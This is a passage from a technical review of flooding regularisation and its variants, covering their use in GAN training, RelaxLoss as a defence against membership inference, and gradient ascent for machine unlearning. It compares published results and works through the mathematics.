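| Wavy boundary | 1% | 94.6 | 94.5 | 94.7 | 95.4 | 0.05 |
| Wavy boundary | 5% | 87.9 | 90.6 | 90.2 | 91.2 | 0.11 |
| Wavy boundary | 10% | 78.5 | 83.9 | 85.8 | 85.1 | 0.25 |

The gains are largest when the most labels are wrong. The accuracy figures understate them, because the test labels contain the same share of errors as the training labels. With 10% of labels flipped, a perfect classifier would score about 90%, so the rise from 82.4% to 87.6% on the spirals closes about two-thirds of the gap to that limit.

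Early stopping accounts for part of the improvement. On the wavy boundary with 10% wrong labels, it improved ordinary training by 5.4 points, and adding flooding gained only another 1.2. Even so, flooding run to the last epoch beat ordinary training with early stopping in eight of the nine rows. The best epoch depends on random features of a particular run, such as the order of the mini-batches, so Ishida and colleagues expect a flood level, which refers to the loss itself, to carry over better to the next run. They used validation to pick the flooded model from 51 runs, one for each level, while ordinary training had one run, so some of the gain could come from having more runs to choose from.

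The chosen levels rise with the noise, as expected, because random label errors raise the lowest expected loss a classifier can reach. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, the best a classifier can do is give each likely label a probability of 0.9, for an expected loss of 0.33. The lowest expected loss is 0.20 at 5% noise and 0.06 at 1%. On the spirals and the wavy boundary, the average chosen level is somewhat below these values at every noise rate. A training loss below these values means that the model has fitted some of the errors.

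### Image benchmarks

The image experiments added no label noise. Ishida and colleagues used five standard data sets and trained for 500 epochs, with flood levels from 0 to 0.10. They used a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units for the handwritten characters and a ResNet, a common type of deep image network, for the colour photographs. "Augmentation" in the table means random crops and mirror images of the training pictures, combined with a step size that is divided by ten twice during training. All figures are test accuracies in per cent without early stopping.

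| Data set | Ordinary | Flooding |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.45 | 98.76 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 92.27 | 93.15 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.38 | 92.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.38 | 75.31 |
| CIFAR-10, augmentation | 88.05 | 89.61 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 46.00 | 45.83 |
| CIFAR-100, augmentation | 63.38 | 63.70 |

Ishida and colleagues also tested versions with weight decay or batch normalisation (rescaling the signals inside the network during training), and repeated everything with early stopping, making 24 comparisons in all. Flooding did better in 18 and slightly worse in four. In the other two, the flood level selected by validation was zero. The best result on every data set used flooding.

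Most of the differences are small. The largest, 1.56 points on CIFAR-10 with augmentation, is 156 of the 10,000 test images, while the drop in accuracy without augmentation is seven images. Ishida and colleagues give a single figure for each setting, with no measure of variation between runs, so a difference of a few tenths of a point means little on its own, and the pattern across the 24 comparisons is better evidence than any one of them. On CIFAR-10, flooding helped most when another regulariser was already in use, which would be odd if the two simply had the same effect.

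The effect on test loss was much clearer. With flooding, the test loss fell, rose as the model began to overfit, and fell again after the training loss reached the flood level. This pattern appeared within about 100 epochs. Researchers already knew of a similar pattern, double descent, in the test error of large models, but Ishida and colleagues believed they were the first to see it in the test loss during training.

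Holland and Nakatani (2024), in *Soft ascent-descent as a stable and flexible alternative to flooding*, repeated the experiments with somewhat different networks and data sets. They found broadly comparable accuracy between ordinary training and flooding, but a large difference in loss. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, the test loss exceeded the training loss by 3.27 for ordinary training and by 1.24 for flooding. On CIFAR-100 the gaps were 7.60 and 3.11. The ordinary model's test loss on CIFAR-10 was therefore above 3.27, which is worse than the 2.30 it would get by giving all ten classes equal probability. Since its accuracy was far above chance, its mistakes must have been extremely confident. Flooding mainly reduces that overconfidence, which helps anyone who relies on the model's probabilities but may barely change which answer the model ranks first.

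### The theorem on mean squared error

Ishida and colleagues also proved a result about the flooded loss as an estimate. Let g be a fixed model, R its true risk (its expected loss on new data) and R̂ its average loss on a random training set. The flooded estimate is R̃ = |R̂ − b| + b. The mean squared error of an estimate is the average, over possible training sets, of its squared distance from R. The theorem states that

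if b ≤ R, then MSE(R̃) ≤ MSE(R̂)

and that the flooded estimate is strictly better if b is below R and R̂ has some chance of falling below b.

The proof compares the two estimates one training set at a time. If R̂ is at least b, they are identical. If R̂ is below b, flooding replaces it with 2b − R̂, its reflection across b. The true risk R is at least b, so the reflection is no further from R than R̂ was. For example, if R is 0.30, b is 0.10 and R̂ is 0.02, the flooded estimate is 0.18, and the error shrinks from 0.28 to 0.12. If b were greater than R, flooding could increase the error. With b still at 0.10 but R at 0.05, an estimate of 0.04 would become 0.16, and the error would grow from 0.01 to 0.11.

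Wrong labels make the condition easier to meet. When 10% of labels are random errors, every classifier has a true risk of at least 0.33, so any flood level up to 0.33 meets the theorem's condition for every model. With clean labels, the lowest possible risk may be close to zero, and whether a given flood level qualifies depends on the model.

The theorem does not prove that training with flooding produces a better model. It applies only to a model chosen without using the training data, for which R̂ is correct on average. A trained model is chosen to fit those data, so its training loss usually underestimates its risk. More accurate risk estimates also don't necessarily lead to a better choice between models. At b = 0.1, for example, models with training losses of 0.02 and 0.18 have the same flooded loss, so the objective does not favour either one.

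The result also does not depend on ascent. By the same reasoning, replacing every R̂ below b with b moves the estimate closer to R. This corresponds to giving the model no gradient below the flood level, a variant that brought no improvement in the preliminary experiments, so the theorem does not identify what makes flooding work in practice.

### Memorisation and flatness

Ishida and colleagues also looked for the cause in two further sets of measurements on the trained networks, the first of which concerned memorisation. A wrongly classified example has a probability of at most 0.5 for its correct answer, so its loss is at least 0.69. At a mean loss of 0.1, up to 14% of the training examples could therefore be wrong, but none has to be. Training accuracy on the image benchmarks eventually dropped as b increased, but it often remained at 100% at the level selected by validation. In those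 cases the better model had still memorised every training label, only with less confidence, which supports their view that the harm comes from zero loss and not from zero error. However, the candidate levels stopped at 0.10, so the search could not have selected a much higher level at which the model misclassified more of the training set.

The second concerned flatness, meaning how little the loss changes when the parameters move slightly. Many researchers expect models in flat regions to do better on new data, since a small mismatch between training and test data then raises the loss less. At the flood level, the loss stays roughly constant while the parameters keep moving, and Ishida and colleagues expected this "random walk" to move the model out of sharp regions. They plotted the loss along a line through the parameters when a mini-batch's loss first fell below the flood level b, and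 again at the end of training. The test loss was lower and flatter in the second plot.

This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it. A line covers very little of a space with millions of dimensions, and some third factor could make a model both flatter and more accurate. Holland and Nakatani note that flatness is not strictly necessary for good performance on new data, although the two often go together. Later work replaced the random-walk explanation with a more specific one, in which alternating descent and ascent steps reduce the size of the gradient.

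### Choosing the level, and where flooding adds nothing

The extra line of code adds almost no computation, but finding b takes a lot. The exhaustive search took 51 training runs for each artificial data set and 11 for each image setting. The runs are independent, so they can happen in parallel, but this doesn't reduce the total computation. *Jitter* (2021) criticises this kind of search as laborious and lacking in rigour, and adds that the best level may change during training, which a constant b cannot allow for.

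Four years after the original paper, Holland and Nakatani still knew of no method for setting the flood level in advance. In their CIFAR-10 trials, the flood level selected by validation averaged 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.06 between trials. Such wide variation could mean that accuracy depends little on the exact level, or that validation is too noisy to find the best one. In ordinary training, when a large model takes a long time to train, a gain of a few tenths of a point may not justify even a handful of extra runs.

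Xie and colleagues tested more carefully whether flooding helps at all. They tuned each method on validation data, then trained it five more times with the chosen settings and averaged the results. Their image models already used weight decay and augmentation, and their language models were versions of BERT, a pretrained text model, with weight decay and dropout. Flooding made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 (94.59% without it, 94.58% with it) or on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs (77.24% and 77.25%). It added 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on recognising duplicate questions, but nothing on judging whether film reviews were positive.

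The CIFAR-10 result is hard to reconcile with the earlier gain of 1.56 points. Xie and colleagues' baseline was more than six points stronger, so one plausible explanation is that better training had left less overfitting for flooding to correct. Flooding also raised the standard deviation of their CIFAR-10 test accuracy between runs from 0.16 to 0.29 points.

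## Why flooding helps, and its later variants, 2021 to 2026

Ishida and colleagues thought of flooding as a random walk that carries the model out of sharp regions once its training loss has reached the flood level b. Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, found that the walk has a direction, because an ascent step followed by a descent step moves the parameters towards places where the gradient is smaller. Most later variants keep the ascent step but change which examples trigger it or how strong it is.

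### What an ascent step and a descent step do together

Two opposite steps of the same size would cancel exactly if the gradient were the same at both ends. It usually isn't, and the descent step uses the gradient at the point that the ascent step has just reached. Write g(θ) for the gradient ∇L(θ), and suppose that the loss is below b at θ and above b after one ascent step. The two updates are then

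θ₁ = θ + ηg(θ)

θ₂ = θ₁ − ηg(θ₁) = θ − η[g(θ + ηg(θ)) − g(θ)]

The square bracket contains the change in the gradient over a short move uphill. For a small step size this is about ηHg, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The squared length of the gradient, ‖g‖², itself has the gradient 2Hg, so

θ₂ ≈ θ − (η²/2)∇‖g(θ)‖²

The pair therefore acts as one small descent step on the squared gradient norm. The ordinary gradient of the loss has dropped out.

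The loss L = ax²/2, with a single parameter x and curvature a, shows the size of the effect. Its gradient is ax, so at learning rate η an ascent step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 + ηa, a descent step multiplies it by 1 − ηa, and the pair multiplies it by 1 − η²a². With η = 0.05, the factor for the pair is 0.75 when the curvature is 10 and 0.9975 when it is 1. Ten pairs remove 94% of the distance at a curvature of 10 and 2.5% at a curvature of 1.

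A network's loss is steep in some directions and shallow in others. A simple example is L = (10x² + y²)/2 with a flood level of 0.05, where x is the steep direction and y the shallow one. Each pair of descent and ascent steps shrinks x much faster than y. Flooding adds some extra ascent steps to keep the total loss from falling, so nearly all of the loss gradually comes from y. At a loss of 0.05, the squared gradient norm is 1.0 if all the loss comes from x, but only 0.1 if it all comes from y, so the model ends up on a gentler slope with the same training loss.

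Karakida and colleagues looked for this in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a flood level of b = 0.05. Around the tenth epoch, the training loss began to reach the flood level and the gradient norm began to fall. A higher initial learning rate left a smaller norm at the end of training, as the theory predicts. Without flooding, the norm ended close to zero at every learning rate because the training loss did too. A small gradient therefore doesn't by itself indicate a good model, and the useful comparison is between models with the same training loss.

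The explanation also fits the failure of the variant that gave the model no gradient below b, since that variant never completes a pair. But the theorem assumes that each step uses the full training set and that one step is enough to cross the flood level. If the two steps use different mini-batches with gradients g₁ and g₂, the ordinary gradients don't fully cancel. They leave a remainder of about η(g₁ − g₂), which can easily be larger than a drift proportional to η². In practice the random walk probably continues, with the drift added to it.

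The order of the steps also matters when they are large, although to a first approximation descent followed by ascent gives the same result as ascent followed by descent. Karakida and colleagues tested both orders as ways to compute an explicit penalty on the gradient norm, added to ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, estimating the penalty from a point uphill reached 87.0% accuracy, compared with 86.2% from a point downhill and 86.3% when the penalty was calculated exactly. When flooding alternates between descent and ascent, the run contains pairs of steps in both orders, so it is unclear how much of the uphill version's advantage it would share.

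Karakida and colleagues explained mathematically why a smaller gradient should improve accuracy, but only for a diagonal linear network, a simple model whose coefficients are differences of squared parameters. They proved that, for small steps and a weak penalty, the uphill version favours solutions with few large coefficients. In simulations with 100 coefficients and 50 examples, where the true rule also had few large coefficients, test loss fell as the ascent step grew, until the step became so large that training diverged.

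### A level for each example

None of this changes the fact that flooding controls only the average loss. To control the loss on each example, Xie and colleagues apply the flood level before averaging. Their method, iFlood, minimises

L_iFlood = (1/N) Σ_i (|L_i − b| + b)

where L_i is the loss on example i. Each example now decides its own sign, so one mini-batch can contain ascent on the examples that the model knows well and descent on the others. This also removes the mismatch between the mini-batch and full-batch objectives. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with b = 0.03, plain flooding left many individual losses far from 0.03, while iFlood brought nearly all of them close to it.

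Xie and colleagues also show that, if a share α of the labels is wrong at random, setting b = −ln(1 − α) minimises an upper bound on the loss that a model of the noise would use. With 10% wrong labels, b is 0.11, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9 for the given label. However, the objective targets this probability on every example, including the mislabelled ones, whereas an ideal two-class classifier would have a loss of 0.11 on the correct labels and 2.30 on the wrong ones. The bound therefore justifies less confidence in general, but it does not help the model distinguish correct labels from wrong ones.

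The end point of iFlood doesn't depend on ascent either. Label smoothing, an older method, replaces the target probability of 1 for the given label with a slightly lower value and spreads the remainder evenly over the other classes. Xie and colleagues show that, with a suitable b, iFlood has the same target probability for the given label. Unlike label smoothing, iFlood doesn't constrain how the model divides the remainder among the other classes. Label smoothing reaches that probability by descent alone, so any benefit specific to ascent has to come from the path that training takes.

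### Levels that follow difficulty

iFlood still uses the same level for every example. In AdaFlood, Bae and colleagues give each example its own level b_i, based on how well a second, auxiliary model does on that example without having trained on it. For classification,

b_i = −ln[(1 − γ)p_i + γ]

where p_i is the auxiliary model's probability for the given label, and γ is a setting between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, an example with p_i = 0.98 gets a level of 0.01, and one with p_i = 0.05 gets 0.64. Without the correction (γ = 0), the second level would be 3.0, and training would push the main model towards the auxiliary model's mistakes. The auxiliary model must not have seen the example, because a network that has memorised a wrong label would give it a low loss and therefore a low level.

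Bae and colleagues compared the three methods on photographs, using a ResNet-18 with augmentation and early stopping. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Data set | Ordinary | Flooding | iFlood | AdaFlood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.65 | 95.63 | 95.63 | 95.72 |
| SVHN, weight decay | 96.07 | 96.13 | 96.05 | 96.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.80 | 87.57 | 87.96 | 88.38 |
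| CIFAR-10, weight decay | 90.35 | 90.09 | 90.57 | 90.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.59 | 55.88 | 56.32 | 57.25 |
| CIFAR-100, weight decay | 61.49 | 60.96 | 61.63 | 62.31 |

AdaFlood performs best in every row, but the differences on SVHN are negligible. Plain flooding does worse than ordinary training in five of the six rows. One reason may be that the lowest flood level searched was 0.01, so flooding could not be turned off during validation. Ishida and colleagues had included zero in their search.

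The methods differed more when Bae and colleagues corrupted the labels. On CIFAR-10, iFlood and AdaFlood clearly beat both plain flooding and ordinary training, and AdaFlood beat iFlood once more than half the labels were wrong. On film reviews, all three flooding methods beat ordinary training, and AdaFlood did better than iFlood above 30% noise. One would expect this if an example's difficulty is a usable sign that its label is wrong.

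In a different task, predicting when the next event in a sequence will happen, plain flooding did at least as well as iFlood on Uber pick-up times, but worse than AdaFlood. One type of model had a root mean squared error of 75.8 with ordinary training, 64.3 with flooding, 67.1 with iFlood and 59.7 with AdaFlood. A second type had an error of 71.0 with ordinary training, 68.6 with either flooding or iFlood, and 54.9 with AdaFlood. The search for b ran from −50 to 5 because the training loss in this task can fall below zero. On Reddit posts, flooding slightly lowered the second model's accuracy at predicting the type of event, from 58.6% to 58.1%.

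AdaFlood requires extra training. Bae and colleagues typically use five auxiliary models, each trained with a different fifth of the data left out. For larger networks, they train one model on all the data, then reset its last layers and retrain them with part of the data held out. This worked equally well on CIFAR-10 and avoided a three- to fourfold increase in auxiliary training time. Later runs on the same data can reuse the levels, but γ still needs tuning.

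### A gradual switch

Flooding and iFlood both apply a full-strength gradient on either side of b, so an example with a loss just below b gets the opposite treatment from one just above it. Holland and Nakatani replaced the abrupt switch with a gradual one in soft ascent-descent, which minimises

b + (1/N) Σ_i ρ(L_i − b), with ρ(u) = √(u² + 1) − 1

Each example's gradient now has the weight u/√(u² + 1), where u is the example's loss minus the flood level b. The weight is zero when the loss equals b and approaches 1 as the loss grows. With b = 0.1, an example with a loss of 3.1 gets a weight of 0.95, one with a loss of 0.2 gets 0.10, and one with a loss of 0.02 gets −0.08.

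A cross-entropy loss cannot be negative, so at this flood level no example can have an ascent weight stronger than −0.10, compared with −1 under iFlood. Despite its name, soft ascent-descent therefore uses only weak ascent. When an example's loss is near the flood level b, the method behaves like a squared penalty on the distance between them. Ishida and colleagues had tried a squared penalty on the batch-average loss and found it somewhat worse than the absolute value.

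Holland and Nakatani judged the methods mainly by the gap between test and training loss at the end of training. With soft ascent-descent the gap was 1.17 on CIFAR-10 and 2.70 on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.24 and 3.11 with flooding. Part of any such reduction is automatic, since a higher training loss narrows the gap even if the test loss stays the same, but soft ascent-descent also had the lowest test loss on all four image data sets in this comparison. It also produced the smallest weights. Accuracy was similar for all the methods, though sharpness-aware minimisation was slightly ahead and used twice the gradient computation.

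A second set of runs included iFlood, which had a smaller gap than soft ascent-descent on CIFAR-100 (2.56 against 2.70) and Fashion-MNIST (0.27 against 0.46), a larger one on CIFAR-10 (1.47 against 1.07), and practically the same gap on SVHN. These results support giving each example its own sign more than they support the gradual switch.

*Jitter* avoids choosing a fixed flood level by drawing a new b at random for every update. In its standard form, b comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so there is nothing to tune. *Jitter* reports larger improvements than flooding. Descent still outweighs ascent at any positive loss, so the effective flood level of about 0.40 that the paper calculates is misleading. At a training loss of 0.1, for example, the random level falls below the loss 54% of the time and above it 46% of the time. The updates amount to ordinary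 descent that weakens as the loss approaches zero, plus a lot of noise.

### Why flooding has remained a minor tool

Flooding has not become a standard part of training, and the results above suggest why. In Bae and colleagues' experiments, weight decay alone raised accuracy by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.9 on CIFAR-100. Adding AdaFlood to weight decay raised accuracy by another 0.5 and 0.8 points, while adding plain flooding lowered it. In Holland and Nakatani's experiments, the flood level selected by validation for CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST was 0.01 in every trial, the lowest level available, which suggests that very little flooding worked best.

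The variants also do little to reduce the work of tuning. Soft ascent-descent still needs a search for b, and AdaFlood replaces that search with training auxiliary models and searching for γ.

Flooding is even less useful for pretraining large language models. They usually train on most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, so their average loss stays far above the levels at which flooding would act. Flooding is better suited to fine-tuning for several epochs on a small data set, but the language experiments of Xie and colleagues and of Bae and colleagues covered sentence classification, not text generation. *Class-wise Flooding Regularization for Imbalanced Image Classification*, from August 2025, applies flooding to image classifiers trained on data in which some classes have far more examples than others.

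### Holding back a discriminator

Flooding has a clearer purpose where a low loss directly causes trouble. In a generative adversarial network, a generator makes images from random numbers, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator is trained using the discriminator's output. If the discriminator becomes too good, its loss drops sharply and the generator no longer gets a useful gradient. *Flooding Regularization for Stable Training of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Yahiro, Ishida and Yokoya, 2024) therefore applies flooding to the discriminator's loss.

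Here theory sets an upper limit on the flood level. In the ideal final state, the generated images match the real ones, and the discriminator gives every image a probability of 0.5 of being real. Its cross-entropy loss is then ln 2, about 0.69, on both kinds of image. Yahiro and colleagues prove that training can end in this state only if the flood levels for both kinds are below ln 2. At a flood level of 0.3, for example, the discriminator gives real images a probability of 0.74 and generated ones 0.26, so the generator can still learn from the difference.

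They first tested this on artificial data with eight clusters of points arranged in a ring. Without flooding, the generator reproduced 4.8 of the eight clusters on average. With a medium flood level applied to each example's loss, it reproduced 7.8. At ln 2 it reproduced only 2.0, and above ln 2 none, as the theory predicts. Flooding the average loss at the medium level did not help reliably, which again favours applying the level to each example. With the Wasserstein loss, an alternative designed for stability, the generator reproduced all eight clusters without flooding.

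On real images, the result depended on which part of the loss Yahiro and colleagues flooded. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance, averaged over five runs. It measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real images, so lower is better.

| Data set | No flooding | Both parts | Real images only | Generated images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.5 | 37.2 | 34.3 | 36.5 |
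| CIFAR-100 | 41.7 | 38.9 | 36.2 | 41.8 |
| STL10 (photographs) | 154.1 | 133.6 | 133.6 | 144.3 |
| CelebA (faces), 64 × 64 pixels | 91.0 | 89.8 | 87.3 | 179.8 |
| CelebA, 128 × 128 pixels | 317.4 | 236.2 | 112.2 | 392.4 |

Flooding only the loss on real images gave the best or joint best result throughout. But on the ring of clusters, it had reduced the number of clusters reproduced to 4.0, while flooding only the loss on generated points had raised it to 8.0. Yahiro and colleagues suggest that the discriminator memorises a limited set of real photographs, but cannot memorise the ring data because it receives new points at every step. This is plausible, but it means that the user has to know which kind of overfitting to expect. The large improvement on the bigger face images mainly reflects fewer failed runs. Four of the five runs collapsed into noise without flooding, compared with one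 with flooding.

### Making training data harder to identify

A very low training loss also reveals information about the training data. In a membership inference attack, someone with access to a model tries to find out whether a particular example, such as a patient's record, was in its training set. The simplest attack computes the model's loss on the example and guesses "yes" if that loss is low. *RelaxLoss* (Chen, Yu and Fritz, 2022) used gradient ascent to make such guesses less reliable.

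RelaxLoss sets a target α for the mean training loss, which plays the same role as a flood level. While a mini-batch's loss is at or above α, training descends as usual. When the loss is below α, the method takes an ascent step in every other epoch. In the epochs between, it trains the model to keep the correct class's probability at its current value p and spread the remaining 1 − p evenly over the other classes.

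The second operation protects accuracy. Suppose ascent has lowered the correct class's probability to 0.4 and one rival class has 0.5, so the model gets the example wrong. Spreading the remaining 0.6 evenly over nine rivals gives each about 0.07, which makes the prediction correct again without changing the loss. Plain flooding has no such safeguard, which matters more here because the loss targets are much higher than usual flood levels.

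Chen and colleagues measured the attack by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training example looks more like training data than a randomly chosen new one. A value of 0.5 means the attack is no better than guessing. For a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the AUC of the simple loss attack was 0.84 after ordinary training, 0.67 with α = 0.5 and 0.57 with α = 1.0. They reported better protection than earlier defences across five data sets of images, medical records and purchases, with accuracy preserved or improved.

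Besides raising the average training loss, ascent also spreads the losses out, because it pushes hardest on examples whose correct answer already has a low probability p (the gradient has size 1 − p). The training losses then overlap more with the losses on new data. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.85 between the variance of the training losses and the success of attacks. The correlation does not isolate the effect of the spread, since a higher target could both increase the variance and weaken the attack in other ways.

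Differential privacy limits how much any single example can influence the model. It offers a guarantee against every possible attack, but it usually lowers accuracy and requires more computation. RelaxLoss has no such guarantee. The AUC is also an average over examples, so even when it is 0.57, an attacker might be able to confidently identify a few unusual ones.

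## Gradient ascent as a way to delete training data, 2019 to 2023

From about 2019, researchers used gradient ascent to remove chosen examples from models already trained on them. They hoped that if descent on an example had put it into the model, ascent on the same example would take it out. *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* (2025) still describes ascent as "effectively reversing the gradient descent process". This description is nearly accurate for one small step, but much less so for a whole training run.

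Researchers had practical reasons to want gradient ascent to work as a way of deleting training data. European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data deleted, and a trained model may have memorised some of it. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) cites the Korean chatbot Iruda, which led to a lawsuit in 2021 after it revealed real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) adds other uses, such as removing copyrighted text, harmful answers and false facts, and keeping up with content rules that change after training. Retraining without the data would deal with most of these cases, but Jang and colleagues estimated that it would take about 3.5 million times as much computation as unlearning.

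### How much of a training run ascent can undo

A model with one parameter w shows that gradient ascent only approximately reverses a descent step. Consider a training example with the loss (w − 1)²/2, a starting point of w = 0 and a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient at 0 is −1, so one descent step moves w to 0.1. Reversing the step with the same gradient would return w to exactly 0. Gradient ascent instead uses the gradient at 0.1, which is −0.9, and moves w to 0.01. This error hardly matters when the steps are small.

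The error is larger if the model trains on other data before A's step is undone. If a step on B follows the step on A, w ends at −0.01. A model trained on B alone would be at −0.10. Subtracting A's original step gives −0.11, because A had moved the starting point of B's step and so made that step slightly larger. If 20 steps on B follow, A's original shift of 0.1 shrinks to 0.012, so subtracting the full 0.1 removes about eight times as much as is left.

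Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, worked this out for a network of any size. They expanded t steps of plain gradient descent around the initial weights w₀:

w_t ≈ w₀ − η Σ_i g_i(w₀) + Σ_i f(i)

Here g_i(w₀) is the gradient of the i-th mini-batch at the initial weights. The term f(i) corrects for the fact that step i really started from weights that earlier steps had changed:

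f(i) = −ηH_i [−η Σ_{j<i} g_j(w₀) + Σ_{j<i} f(j)]

where H_i is the Hessian of that mini-batch's loss at w₀. In the example with A followed by B, the two gradients cancel and f contributes the whole final value of −0.01.

The sum of gradients does not depend on the order of the data, so removing an example from it is easy. With m epochs and mini-batches of size b, one adds back ηm/b times the example's gradient at w₀. Removing the example from the corrections is harder, because it affects the correction for its own step and for every later step. Thudi and colleagues calculate that removing even the largest of these terms takes at least 1/b as much computation as training, so with one example per mini-batch it takes at least as much as training itself.

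They therefore leave the corrections in place and estimate the resulting error as

e = η² ‖w_t − w₀‖ σ (t − 1)/2

where σ is the average, over the training steps, of the loss's largest curvature. Adding back a gradient works best after a few small steps that have not moved the weights far, across a part of the loss that is nearly flat or straight. That describes a short fine-tuning run better than pretraining. For two image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the estimated error rose almost linearly with the number of steps over five epochs.

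Ordinary gradient ascent is further from undoing training, because it uses gradients at the final weights rather than at the initial weights w₀. If the model has memorised an example, the final gradient for that example is close to zero, however large the early gradients were.

The expansion for plain gradient descent also leaves out the effects of the optimiser. Momentum carries part of each gradient into later updates. At the common setting of 0.9, a gradient's total effect, spread over many steps, is ten times its effect on the first update. Adam also rescales each update according to the recent size of the gradients, so a deleted example will have changed the size of steps taken on other data. Reversing the sign of new gradients does not undo these effects.

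A better argument for ascent relies on the gradients at a minimum of the total training loss, not on retracing the path. The gradients of the forget set and the retain set add up to zero there, so an ascent step on the forget set is identical to a descent step on the retain set. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) uses this identity to avoid needing the retained data. In the example, the total loss of A and B is lowest at w = 0, and ascent on A moves w towards −1, where training on B alone would end.

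The direction is right, but the gradient of A does not show how far to go. For a quadratic loss, the correct step is the gradient divided by the curvature of the retain loss, which here gives a single step of size 1. Repeated ascent on A continues past −1, where the gradient of A is twice as large as at the start. In a network that has memorised all its data, both gradients are so small that they provide little guidance. *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (Di, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) derives an approximate condition under which ascent reproduces the retrained model. The forget-set gradients of the original and retrained models must match in a specific way. Otherwise, ascent can produce a model further from the retrained one than the original was.

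### Subtracting recorded updates

One response was to record the updates during training instead of reconstructing them later. In *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) record which examples were in each mini-batch and how that mini-batch changed the parameters. To delete an example, they subtract the changes from every mini-batch that contained it. These are the updates the optimiser actually made, so the method doesn't need to recompute gradients at different parameters.

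Subtracting an update does not correct the updates that came after it, as the paper acknowledges. If a model trains on three mini-batches, subtracting the change from the second does not give the model that training on only the first and third would have produced. The subtraction also removes what the model learned from the other examples in the same mini-batches. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that the model gets worse in proportion to the number of affected mini-batches. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) suggests grouping the examples that people are most likely to want deleted, so that fewer mini-batches are affected.

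Thudi and colleagues compared models treated this way with retrained ones across 27 training set-ups. They measured the distance between the two sets of weights and how confidently a membership inference attack identified the deleted example. The two measures were barely correlated (−0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100). An example can therefore look forgotten to an attacker while the weights remain far from those of a retrained model. Distance between weights is also an imperfect standard, because reordering a network's neurons changes its weights but not its outputs.

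The method needs too much storage to be practical for large language models. A model with a billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would need 2 gigabytes per logged step, or 200 terabytes for 100,000 steps. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) adds that developers have to decide before training begins to keep the log.

### Too little forgetting, or too much

Golatkar and colleagues tested fine-tuning with the gradient reversed on the forget set as a simple baseline for their own method, which adds noise to the weights. Their image classifier was pretrained on CIFAR-100 and then trained on CIFAR-10. When they tried to remove 100 images of one class, the model treated with ascent still classified all of them correctly, while a model retrained without them misclassified 19.3%. When they removed a whole class, both models misclassified all of its images.

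Removing a whole class is easier by this measure. A model that has never seen a class never predicts it, so its error on that class is 100% and ascent cannot overshoot. If only 100 images of a class are removed, a model trained without them still recognises most of them because it has learned from the rest of the class. Golatkar and colleagues also fine-tuned the treated models on the forgotten data. The models quickly recovered their old performance, which suggests that ascent had changed the outputs but left much of the information in the weights.

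The comparison by Di and colleagues shows both kinds of failure. All the models in the table are ResNet-18 classifiers. "Forget error" is the percentage of the forget set that a model misclassifies. When the forget set is a whole class, test accuracy excludes that class.

| Data to forget | Forget error, ascent | Forget error, retrained | Test accuracy, ascent | Test accuracy, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
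| CIFAR-10, random 10% | 0.56 | 8.07 | 94.55 | 91.61 |
| CIFAR-100, random 10% | 2.58 | 29.47 | 76.09 | 70.51 |
| CIFAR-10, one class | 25.19 | 100.00 | 73.10 | 94.50 |
| ImageNet, one class | 81.23 | 100.00 | 64.72 | 69.57 |
| CIFAR-100, one of five subclasses in a group | 87.93 | 13.33 | 64.07 | 81.23 |

After gradient ascent, the model misclassified about 28 of the 5,000 images in the random tenth of CIFAR-10, compared with about 400 after retraining. Ascent took 0.31 minutes instead of 24.66, partly because it did so little. Di and colleagues attribute this small effect to the tiny gradients of memorised examples. The higher test accuracy after ascent does not count in its favour, because the model still benefits from data it was supposed to forget.

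The last row shows the opposite problem. The model had to classify images into 20 broad groups, and the forget set was one of the five subclasses in a group. A model retrained without that subclass still recognises most of its images because they resemble the rest of the group. Ascent raised the error on the forget set far above the retrained model's and lowered test accuracy by 17 points. When ascent was used to forget one CIFAR-10 class, accuracy on the other classes fell by 21 points, yet the model still recognised three-quarters of the images in the forgotten class.

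### Gradient difference and its weighting

Gradient difference was meant to prevent this damage by descending on the retain set at the same time. Di and colleagues write the combined loss with a single weight p between 0 and 1:

L = p L_r − (1 − p) L_f

Maini and colleagues credit gradient difference to *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and Stone, 2022), and other work on language models has repeated the attribution. But the method Liu and colleagues propose is quite different, as it achieves exact unlearning by keeping extra models. They also warn that making a model as wrong as possible on deleted data is not private. If the model has learned related tasks that should help with the deleted one, random performance on the deleted task reveals that somebody asked for the deletion.

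The effect of p depends on whether L_r and L_f are average or total losses. Suppose the forget set has 100 images and the retain set has 49,900. At p = 0.5, each image in the forget set has 499 times the weight of a retained one if the losses are averages, and the same weight if they are totals.

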